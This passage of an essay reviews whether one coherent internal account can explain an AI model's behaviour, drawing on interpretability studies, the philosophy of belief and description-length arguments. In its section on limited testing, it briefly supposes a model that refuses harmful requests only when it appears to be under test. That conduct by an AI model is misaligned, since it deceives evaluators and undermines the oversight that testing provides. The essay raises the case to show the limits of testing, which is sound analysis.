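# Semantic Coherence in AI Models: Whether One Internal Explanation Can Cover All Their Behaviour

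## What the requirement says and what would count as meeting it

An AI model as a whole is semantically coherent when one consistent, meaningful account of its internal states and processes explains all its observable behaviour. This account identifies which internal states the model has, what they represent and how they produce its behaviour. Suppose a language model answers a question about the boiling point of water, advises a cook in the mountains and writes a physics exercise. If the model is coherent, the same internal state, something like a belief about boiling and air pressure, would help explain all three outputs. An incoherent model might need a separate explanation for each output, and those explanations might contradict one another.

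No single text introduced the requirement that models be coherent in this sense. Its parts come from interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks), the philosophy of explanation, and tests of whether models contradict themselves.

"Semantic coherence" also has other meanings. *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2025) applies it to the concepts within one explanation. A rule that predicts a high salary from "married" and "wife" counts as more coherent than one that mixes age, family status and working hours, because "married" and "wife" both concern family life. The paper's method, CORIFEE-Coh, builds rules out of concepts that lie close together in a knowledge graph. *The Recursive Coherence Principle* (Williams, 2025) uses the term to mean that reasoning steps preserve the meaning of what they operate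 on. In explainable AI, which produces explanations of automated decisions for users, "coherence" can mean that a system's later decisions and explanations fit its earlier ones, as in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025). A system could do well by any of these standards and still have no single account of its internals.

### What an account can refer to

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes while producing a particular output, so they change with every input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a street corner. A mechanism is a part of the computation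 that causes a particular behaviour. Researchers call a mechanism a circuit when they describe it as a set of connected components.

Researchers often look for features by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the network's activations, such as the location of a simulated taxi. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes as it should if they have their supposed meaning.

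A local explanation covers one decision and the inputs close to it, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Many good local explanations need not combine into a global one. Dix and colleagues describe combining local rules until they cover all inputs. Where two rules overlap, they may give different decisions, and even where the decisions agree, the reasons differ. They give the example of a man who likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small and later likes a blue Mini because it is blue. His choices are fairly consistent, but his reasons don't obviously belong to one set of preferences. They might if he was comparing each car with a different alternative.

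### Three readings of the requirement

Someone who asks for coherence may want only that a model's outputs agree with one another. On this behavioural reading, a model that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia in one place should not give Sydney in another. Anyone can test this without looking inside the model, and the test is worth running, but a model can pass it even if its answers to different questions are unrelated. For example, someone could build a quiz machine for 1,000 unrelated yes/no questions by tossing a coin for each answer and storing that answer under five different wordings of the question. The machine would never contradict itself, but its answer to one question would not help predict its answer to any other, and a complete description of its "views" would need 1,000 separate entries.

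The quiz machine fails the latent-state reading, which asks for a small set of states that predict outputs across contexts. A latent state is a quantity that nobody observes directly; researchers infer it from behaviour or activations and use it to predict further behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a formula that comes close to measuring this. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, their "co-explanation" is

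log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − [log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)]

or, in words, how much better E predicts the observations together than it predicts them one at a time. Suppose that ten answers all follow one hidden yes/no state, and that the state is equally likely to be either. Each answer alone has probability 1/2, so the separate predictions multiply to 1/1,024. The pattern as a whole has probability 1/2. With logarithms to base 2 the difference is 9 bits, a bit being the information in one yes/no answer. For ten different questions put to the quiz machine, with the coin-tossing as the explanation, it is zero.

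Outputs alone can mislead about whether such states exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the network design behind current language models) on taxi rides through Manhattan, then reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' routes. Nearly every turn in the routes was valid, but the maps were incoherent. They included streets with physically impossible orientations, even though the procedure favoured the models by adding real streets wherever these could account for a route. To rule out that a model had the right map and only made mistakes in writing out its routes, the researchers also added artificial errors to routes from the true map and compared the results.

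Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the most accurate of these models, which had made legal turns 99% of the time. They found a feature for almost every intersection, and could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then suited the new position in more than half of the trials. One of the original tests had compared pairs of routes that end at the same place and so should permit the same continuations. Many pairs failed that test. But in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including 94 that had failed, the activations after both routes encoded the correct shared intersection.

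The model's illegal turns came from how it used the map. Thousands of intersection features share a small part of the model's activations, and when the signal for the current position is weak, the feature for a wrong intersection can override it and produce an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Their study covers a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, and they leave open whether the findings extend to richer settings. Still, it shows that the readings are not simply stronger and weaker versions of one requirement. A compact account can cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, so one may exist even when the model's outputs disagree with one another.

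The mechanistic reading is stricter still, because it requires that the same internal mechanisms cause the outputs that the account groups together. A calculator with one adding circuit for when the first number is even and another for when it is odd would fail this test. One latent state, the sum, predicts everything on the display, but if the "odd" circuit breaks, only the additions that start with an odd number go wrong. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found something similar in networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, an experimental website where users interactively evolved pictures generated by neural networks (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026). Networks with identical outputs had very different internal structures depending on how they were produced. In a unified network, one function does each job wherever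 it comes up, while in a fractured one, several parts do the same job in slightly different ways, like software full of altered copies of one routine.

The two networks draw the same picture, so any set of latent states that predicts one network's output also predicts the other's, and only examining their internals can tell them apart. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes unified representation as a demanding constraint that few of the possible solutions to a problem satisfy. A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and the example shows only that unified and non-unified representations can produce the same behaviour.

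A model can meet the requirement with more than one mechanism. The taxi model has one that favours legal turns and another, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, that favours turns towards the destination. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the model rarely reached distant destinations. This is still one explanation with several parts, each with a fixed role. The mechanistic reading rules out a model that uses different mechanisms for the same job in different contexts. This idea is related to what philosophers call systematicity, the link between being able to think one thought and being able to think its close variants.

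### Why a list of the weights does not count

A complete list of a network's weights and operations would trivially satisfy even the mechanistic reading. It is a single account, it contains no contradictions, and anyone with enough time could calculate every output from it. If that counted, every neural network would be coherent and the requirement would rule nothing out.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same puzzle about understanding. Researchers can define a network that recognises objects in under 100 lines of code, and after training they have a complete description of it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They think the description needs to be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has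 found comparable rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, reaches a similar position from the theory of algorithms. The sequence of matrices that makes up a network fits his formal definition of an algorithm, but he does not consider it informative, because he thinks an algorithm should give people a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out.

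As well as being short, the account must use terms that mean something to a person, such as an intersection, a compass bearing or a belief about boiling water. Lillicrap and Kording report that methods for compressing networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, could not readily go below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand the compressed versions either.

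It also has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the behaviour. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true/false inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. ARC scores an explanation by adding the information it contains to the surprise that remains once it is known, both measured in bits. With no explanation, the score is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and brings the total down to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half, so the final OR always has one true input. This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

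The instruction "output TRUE" reproduces all 256 results and is shorter than any of this, but it describes no gate in the circuit, so someone who relied on it couldn't tell what would happen if a gate failed. Faithfulness may not narrow the choice to one explanation either, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two published explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

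The last condition is a stated scope, meaning the inputs and behaviours that the account is meant to cover. In the taxi model, the position signal weakens sharply when the model has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This happens in only 0.1% of cases on rides like those in training, so an account with the map and the compass but no interference would do well on them. On the harder test that yields the tangled maps, it happens in 5.4% of cases. Anyone claiming that the model steers by a faithful map therefore needs to say which rides the claim covers.

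An account of a language model could leave the facts the model knows in a store and explain how the model retrieves and combines them. Limiting the account's scope in this way would answer an objection suggested by Lillicrap and Kording's argument, that no knowledgeable model could be coherent if an account had to compress all those facts. Much of what a capable system knows has no short description, because the world itself can't be described briefly. For example, no principle generates the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a similar division for brains, between compact principles and incompressible data, though they use it to argue for studying how networks learn instead of what they contain afterwards.

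### A rule and its exceptions

One standard way to judge whether an explanation is short enough is the minimum description length principle. In its simplest version, as given in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, used it to construct decision trees, which classify cases by a series of questions. Patterson (2001), in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, points out that someone who already has such a classifier needs to be told only the exceptions.

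A classifier that approves or refuses loans might use four yes/no attributes: whether the applicant has a job, owns a home, has defaulted before and has a guarantor. Four attributes give 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs, so a table of the classifier's answers takes 16 bits, one per input. Most of the answers might follow a rule such as "approve if the applicant has a job and has never defaulted". Specifying the rule takes about 6 bits, because a rule of this type can require a yes, require a no or ignore the answer for each attribute, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. An exception is an input on which the classifier does the opposite of what the rule predicts, and each one takes 4 bits to identify among the 16 inputs.

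The description takes 6 bits with no exceptions, 10 with one, 14 with two, and 18 with three. With three exceptions, describing the classifier with the rule takes at least as many bits as describing it with the table.

The coding is simplified, and changing it moves the crossing point. The order of the exceptions carries no information, so three of them need only about 9.1 bits, which brings the total down to 15.1. But the description should also state how many exceptions there are, which adds about 4 bits and takes the total past 16 again. A language with a single word for "has a job and has never defaulted" would make the rule shorter still. Nothing about the classifier itself changes at three exceptions. Under any reasonable coding, each exception reduces the number of bits saved, so coherence comes in degrees. A model is more coherent when a short account covers more of its behaviour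 and leaves less to be listed as special cases.

Most possible systems would score badly. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible loan classifiers, and 81 rules with at most two exceptions each can describe no more than 11,097 of them, about 17%. Seiller proves a general result of this kind, that the proportion of programs of size n with a succinct description falls towards zero as n increases. He calls a description succinct if its size is at most f(n), where f is some function that grows more slowly than n. But training does not pick weights at random, and Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain structure that would make them exceptions.

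If a network has simply memorised unrelated facts, there may be no rule that explains it better than the table. ARC considers the table a good enough explanation in that case, which seems right for ARC's purposes. On that view, the network can be fully explained but, like the quiz machine, is hardly coherent.

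## The case for requiring one account

*Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) makes the fullest philosophical case for demanding coherence from AI, starting with what users need from a model's outputs. It points out that a neural network can be opaque to its builders, who cannot follow its calculations, and to its users, who cannot see why they should accept a particular answer. Queloz thinks a model's explanation of an answer helps users only if it fits with the model's other explanations. A model that invented a new principle to justify each answer would give users little reason to trust it, even though it explained everything it did.

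He therefore asks for systematicity, meaning that a model's outputs should fit into one body of thought. That body of thought should be consistent (free of contradictions), coherent (its claims rationally support one another), comprehensive (without obvious gaps), principled (particular claims fall under general principles) and parsimonious (those principles are few). These qualities come in degrees and can conflict. For example, covering more cases may take more principles.

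This is broader than the systematicity mentioned earlier, the link between being able to think one thought and being able to think its close variants. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were a poor way to explain that link. Their systematicity concerns which thoughts a thinker can form, whether or not the thinker believes them. Someone who believes that humans walk dogs can also form the thought that dogs walk humans. A model could therefore have this ability in full and still contradict itself on every topic. Queloz thinks recent networks have greatly weakened Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but that language models have yet to meet his own broader one, which he calls the "hard systematicity challenge".

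### Five reasons for wanting systematic thought

People often fall short of this ideal too, so Queloz asks what they gain by striving for it. He identifies five functions and argues that all five also apply to AI.

The most basic argument is that thinking about the world at all involves some concern for consistency. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Someone who saw it as straight in the air and bent in the water, and didn't care about the conflict, would not be treating these as two views of one stick. Queloz takes this point from Kant and other Enlightenment philosophers. He understands a language model's "striving" for consistency as a set of dispositions to produce outputs that fit together and to correct or mitigate conflicts. A model that asserted both a claim and its denial, and had no such dispositions, would no longer seem to be thinking.

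Systematic thought also helps people understand what they are told. To understand that something is a dog, a person has to know some of what follows from that, such as that it could be a pet and that it isn't a bird. Similarly, a scientist may not properly understand a hypothesis from a neural network without seeing which observations support it and which general principles it falls under. Queloz is concerned here with the scientist's understanding and does not require the model to have any.

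People also judge a claim by how well it fits what they already believe, and they have a reason to reject it if it conflicts with much of that. Queloz thinks that trusting an AI's output is a matter of deciding whether to accept it, and that a model can help by showing how its answer connects with other things its users believe.

His fourth reason is that working out how beliefs fit together helps people criticise them, because it can expose conflicts nobody had noticed. This is partly why people expect judges and hospital ethics committees to show how their decisions follow from general principles. Those affected can then check whether similar cases were treated alike. Queloz wants the same check on AI systems that might be biased.

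Finally, people find organised material easier to learn, remember and believe. In the sixteenth century, Protestant theologians began publishing "systems" of doctrine because followers of the new faith were confused about what they were supposed to believe. Unlike a book, an AI model can adjust how much it organises an answer to suit the person asking.

These are good reasons for wanting systematic outputs, but they only partly support a demand for one account of a model's internals. A well-organised lesson teaches just as well whatever process produced it. The critical function comes closest to requiring more than systematic outputs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job applicants, recommends some and gives its reasons. The model might rely on race or gender while giving quite different reasons. Even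 if those reasons were consistent, principled and few, the model would still be discriminating against applicants. Checking for this requires an account of the process that produced the recommendations.

### Beliefs as what best explains behaviour

A second argument comes from interpretationism, a theory of what beliefs are. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The definition does not require consciousness, and very simple creatures could meet it.

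Donald Davidson developed one version in the 1970s by considering how to interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. The interpreter can sensibly start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about them. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Davidson also required beliefs to form a largely coherent system, so an isolated "belief" that fits with nothing else would not be a belief. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction, arguing that people can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps them predict what it will do.

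Attributing contradictory beliefs to someone helps very little in predicting what they will do. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella to work but leaves her washing outside. An observer could explain the umbrella by saying she thinks it will rain, and the washing by saying she thinks it won't. Each explanation fits one action, but together they don't help predict whether she will water the garden. Attributing a belief to her is useful only if it helps explain several things she does, which is also what the co-explanation formula rewards.

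A related argument is that nothing could have just one belief. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, adapts an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. A robot says "The cat is on the mat" whenever someone shows it a cat on a mat, and can say nothing else. There is no good reason to credit the robot with even that one thought unless it can also do something with related thoughts, such as that the mat is on the cat.

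If these arguments are right, any beliefs a model has must mostly fit together, but the arguments do not show that a model must have beliefs. Someone who found a model hopelessly inconsistent could conclude that the concept of belief does not apply to it and keep using it as a tool. The arguments also allow for a lot of inconsistency. Psychologists have documented many contradictions in human thinking, as Queloz acknowledges, yet few people conclude that humans have no beliefs.

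Interpretationism also does not settle whether the beliefs belong to the model as a whole. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack newsletter, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that each conversation is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that looking for a single set for the whole model is misguided. Researchers can test whether one set of beliefs predicts a model's behaviour across conversations, but interpretationism does not guarantee that it will.

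It has even less to offer the mechanistic reading, because in its pure form it would assign the same beliefs to a unified network and a fractured one if they behaved identically. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives a reason to look at internal states as well. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions, and a purely physical explanation will differ from one set of conditions to the next. If the squirrel has a goal and some representation of the space around it, one explanation covers them all. On Yetman's definition, this representation has to play a causal role in the behaviour, not merely help an observer describe it.

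### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

Herrmann and Levinstein also look inside the model, partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. To learn which of two events a person thinks more likely, a researcher can offer them a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter a model's activations in far more detail than they can read and alter activity in a person's brain.

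They focus on an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model outputs. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, which it can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means the representation is mostly right on settled questions the model should know about, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Use means it guides the model's outputs. The other two criteria, coherence and uniformity, bear directly on whether there is one account.

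Coherence requires beliefs to be logically consistent, or nearly so. If the model represents degrees of belief, these should obey the rules of probability. A model that is 90% confident that Paris is in France should be 10% confident that it is not. Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same value. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the representation should be rich, so that a method for reading the model's belief in two sentences also works on the two joined by "and". They want to be able to interpret the model as having roughly one view of the world.

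Uniformity requires that a model use the same representation in every domain and that researchers be able to read it the same way each time. Suppose a model stored truth about cities and truth about numbers along the same line in its activations, but in opposite directions, so that a high value meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. The model would fail this criterion even if its beliefs in each domain were perfectly consistent, because a researcher who had learned to read the representation on cities would get everything about numbers backwards. Uniformity is the criterion closest to the mechanistic reading.

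Coherence alone cannot identify a belief, because many other representations are equally coherent. A representation of what is true in some fictional world could obey every rule of logic. So could one that tracked whether a claim is both true and easy to verify, at least on the sentences researchers normally use for testing. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that language models may have nothing that meets their criteria. If so, they think describing the models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

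### The argument from limited testing

For safety, the reason to want one account is that developers have to judge how a model will behave in situations they have never tested. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a model may meet.
2. Results in tested situations are evidence about untested ones only if the same account governs the model's behaviour in both.
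3. If a model is not coherent, there is no reason to expect the same account to govern both.
4. So a test passed by an incoherent model supports little beyond itself.

Tests cover a tiny share of possible situations. If 100 yes/no features, such as whether the user is a doctor and whether the conversation is in French, were enough to describe a situation, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A billion different tests would cover roughly one in 10²¹ of them. But low coverage is not a problem in itself, since pollsters learn about millions of voters by questioning a thousand or so.

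An earlier study by Levinstein and Herrmann shows the risk in generalising from a narrow test. They examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did very well on the original data, which contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in sentences without negation. This was a failure of the probes and doesn't show that the language model was incoherent.

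Even so, tests can be informative where no single account governs everything. If a developer tests a random sample of the situations a model will meet, they can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate without knowing how it works. Suppose the model fails in a proportion p of those situations and the developer tests n of them. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the model passes all of 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails at most about 0.1% of the time.

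It applies even to the quiz machine, whose 1,000 answers came from coin tosses. If an examiner checked 300 of its answers at random and found them all correct, they could be 95% confident that no more than about ten of the 1,000 were wrong. Coin tosses would be very unlikely to produce that result, but the inference would still be sound, even though no answer helps predict any other.

Sampling has limits that matter for safety. A failure rate of 0.1% in a service with ten million conversations a day means 10,000 failures a day. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in ten million. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. But developers write many tests before release, when they don't know how people will use the model, and some users will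 deliberately look for inputs that make it fail. The examiner could check all 1,000 of the quiz machine's answers and learn nothing about how it would handle a 1,001st question.

Something has to connect the tests with situations outside the sampled population, and a shared account could do this. Suppose the squirrel has reached the feeder by three routes. There is reason to expect it to manage a fourth if it has a map and a goal, but not if it has only learned three fixed sequences of movements. A shared map does not guarantee success, though. Yetman points out that someone holding a map upside down will fail as reliably as someone holding it properly will succeed.

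This reasoning still doesn't require the whole model to be coherent. Suppose a model has one mechanism for medical questions and another for legal ones. A developer who knows where the boundary lies can use tests on some medical questions as evidence about others, and can test legal questions separately. A well-understood collection of mechanisms could be easier to predict than a coherent model that nobody understood.

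Coherence isn't enough either. "The model refuses harmful requests" is a short, consistent account, and so is "the model refuses harmful requests when it appears to be under test". Both predict that the model will pass every test it recognises as a test, but only the first predicts that it will also refuse when it doesn't think it is being tested. More such tests would not distinguish between the two accounts, although examining the model's activations might.

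So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than intended. To rely on test results in situations that weren't sampled, a developer needs a well-supported account that covers both the tests and those particular situations. Coherence would make this easier, because the developer would have one account to find and check instead of many.

### How much coherence a model needs

Queloz thinks the need for systematicity depends on the model, which of the five functions systematicity has to serve, and for whom. A companion chatbot has to keep up the impression of a stable point of view, which mainly requires consistency. A model that assists with fundamental research should also connect its claims with a small number of general principles. For coding or trivia, it may not matter if the model seems to be only matching patterns, and a model that derived everything from first principles would be useless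 for most creative work.

Someone who wants coherence for safety reasons could reply that one general-purpose model may do all these jobs, so the most demanding job should set the standard. This is persuasive where a failure in one use could cause harm in another, but less so for a model that only plays Go. The requirement can allow for this difference by limiting what the account must cover. Queloz's reasons are also mostly about what users need from outputs, and he accepts that developers may primarily need mechanistic explanations. A developer worried about rare failures may therefore need a detailed account of a model even if its users would be satisfied with much less detail.

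### When a coherent explanation is wrong

Another objection is that coherence can make a false explanation convincing. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two technical tasks, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model looked at measurements, proposed a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

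In one task, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 settings for the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The measurements showed only indirectly what was happening inside the processor. In the other task, the model chose among 24 possible changes to the training of a small image-recognition network, and the measurements showed much more directly how training was going. Chacón Sartori counted how often the chosen change improved the result and how often the model's hypothesis matched the changes in the measurements.

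| Task | Changes that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting network training | 60% | 90% |

In one of the compiler runs, the model predicted that processing several data items at once would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became at most 1.27% faster, but the cache miss rate hardly changed. In the training task, the model correctly attributed the unstable training to a new optimisation method. It then tried to fix this by limiting the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

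The exact percentages should be read with caution. Chacón Sartori estimates that the figures for hypotheses could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, and claims only to show that the pattern is possible, not that it is common. In a separate comparison of how many past rounds the model could see, the average success rate of its changes was 33.3% with five rounds and 20% with ten, compared with 72% in the main result. He also treated every explanation as coherent without measuring coherence, because the required output format made the model connect its observations, hypothesis and action.

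Even with these weaknesses, the compiler example shows that an explanation can be coherent and still be wrong about the cause. This is a reason not to rely on coherence alone when deciding whether to accept an output. Queloz doesn't propose doing so, and notes that scientific theories also have to agree with observation. The example doesn't refute the requirement of one account, because that account has to be faithful as well as consistent. The requirement also concerns an account of the model itself, while the model's explanations in the example were about compilers and training runs.

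A model that is wrong about the world can still be coherent. Perhaps it chose the change because it falsely believed this would reduce cache misses, and the program got faster for some other reason. One account would then explain both what it wrote and what it did. Chacón Sartori concludes instead that the model's actions are not properly based on its explanations. His figures can't establish this, because they measure how often the explanations and the changes were each right, not whether the explanations caused the changes. A better test would be to alter the model's hypothesis and see whether it then chose a different change.

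## The view that a model is a collection of separate mechanisms

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks it may be a mistake to assume that one account could cover all of a language model's behaviour. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that asking why a model contradicts itself is like asking why a book recommends pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. There is no answer to what the book really thinks, because it's a book. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which retells the interview, a model that gives contradictory answers is using different parts of itself, with no central authority to coordinate them.

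Everyone in this debate accepts that a network contains many mechanisms. Even the taxi model had one for legal turns and another for heading towards the destination. Batson adds that mechanisms dealing with the same subject need not share information about it or give consistent results.

### The banana experiment

Batson's comparison comes from an experiment on how Claude handles simple facts. According to The Decoder, Claude uses one mechanism to recall that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

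Anthropic's own account is narrower. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether bananas are yellow. It answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered no. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

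The researchers instead found a mechanism involving attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. Each head scores the earlier words, and the scores determine which words it takes information from. In some heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, features for "yellow" and "banana" together raised the score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In others, called discordance heads, the effects were reversed. The concordance heads feed into features for plausible properties and correct answers, which lead to a yes, while the discordance heads feed into features for statements that don't fit, which lead to a no.

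Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation on the question about yellow by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in only the input to these heads. The answer changed to no. Changing the output of a single head could be enough to flip an answer, though turning a no into a yes required a stronger intervention. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that it must pass every check to be accepted and one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

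This is good evidence about how Claude checks a statement, but Kamath and colleagues did not trace how it produces "yellow" when someone asks what colour bananas are, so they could not show that the two mechanisms are unconnected. Their failure to find a recall step is also weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artifacts of the tools. The example also contains no contradiction, since Claude gets the colour right and a model can have two mechanisms for the same fact without holding conflicting beliefs about it.

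The same heads also helped to check sums. When the researchers asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads responded to the match between the 5 and a feature for numbers that are five apart. When they changed the 5 to a 6, the discordance heads responded instead. Claude seems to have some general machinery for checking whether things fit, which it uses for both fruit and arithmetic. This counts against the comparison with a book, because nothing on page five of a book helps to produce page 17.

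### When calculating and checking disagree

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of disagreement. It tested four small language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on short problems about adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a worked solution, and the models had to say whether it was valid. A flawed solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples. When the error was in the sum, the models correctly judged between 61% and 99% of the pairs of flawed and sound solutions, depending on the model.

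The researchers then put the same error in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane has 16 apples. All four models struggled, and the smallest general-purpose one, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got only about 12% of these pairs right. Yet every model gave the correct result 100% of the time when it completed the sum itself.

The models were mostly checking whether the two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues found heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to matching digits, and could control the verdict by replacing the activations of just six of these heads. A probe could read the correct sum from the activations only in the higher layers, after most of the checking was done. When they copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the doubly wrong solutions rose by around 81 percentage points.

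Here two mechanisms conflict. The hypothesis that the model believes 5 + 8 = 13 explains its arithmetic but not its marking. The study covers only very easy sums and small models, but the structure of transformers gives a reason to expect something similar elsewhere. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* points out that information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so the model can't use a mechanism to verify something and then use the same mechanism again to calculate. If it needs the ability at two stages, it may need two copies of the mechanism. A model that writes out its working can get round this, because the written text passes through all the layers again.

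### Many rules of thumb for one job

Arithmetic had already provided an example of separate mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that individual neurons in language models responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and made answers that fitted the pattern more likely. Together, these rules of thumb explained most of the models' accuracy, rather than a textbook method or a store of memorised answers.

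Using several rules of thumb to add numbers does not necessarily make a model fragmented. If the same rules contribute whenever the model adds two numbers, they are parts of one untidy procedure. It would be more worrying if the model added prices in one way and ages in another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. Their results for languages were mixed, with some circuits specific to one language and others working across languages.

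Kumar and colleagues found something closer to real fragmentation in networks that draw pictures. They took pictures that people had evolved on Picbreeder, including a skull, and trained other networks to reproduce them by the usual method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In the evolved network that draws the skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face. Comparable changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any meaningful feature. The trained network's representation is fractured and also "entangled", the researchers' term for mixing things that should be independent.

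They hypothesize that large models have the same defects. The addition circuitry in Claude shows that a language model can use one mechanism in many contexts, but neither result establishes how common such reuse is.

### Concepts that models can define but not apply

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for disagreement within a model's grasp of a concept. People tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few exam questions can expose the mistake. The researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set for which

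f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

for every interpretation f that a human might have. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain constraints, and 40% of the time to edit one as instructed. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. The paper doubles this figure to 0.55 so that guessing scores 1, which the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises for making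 the results look worse.

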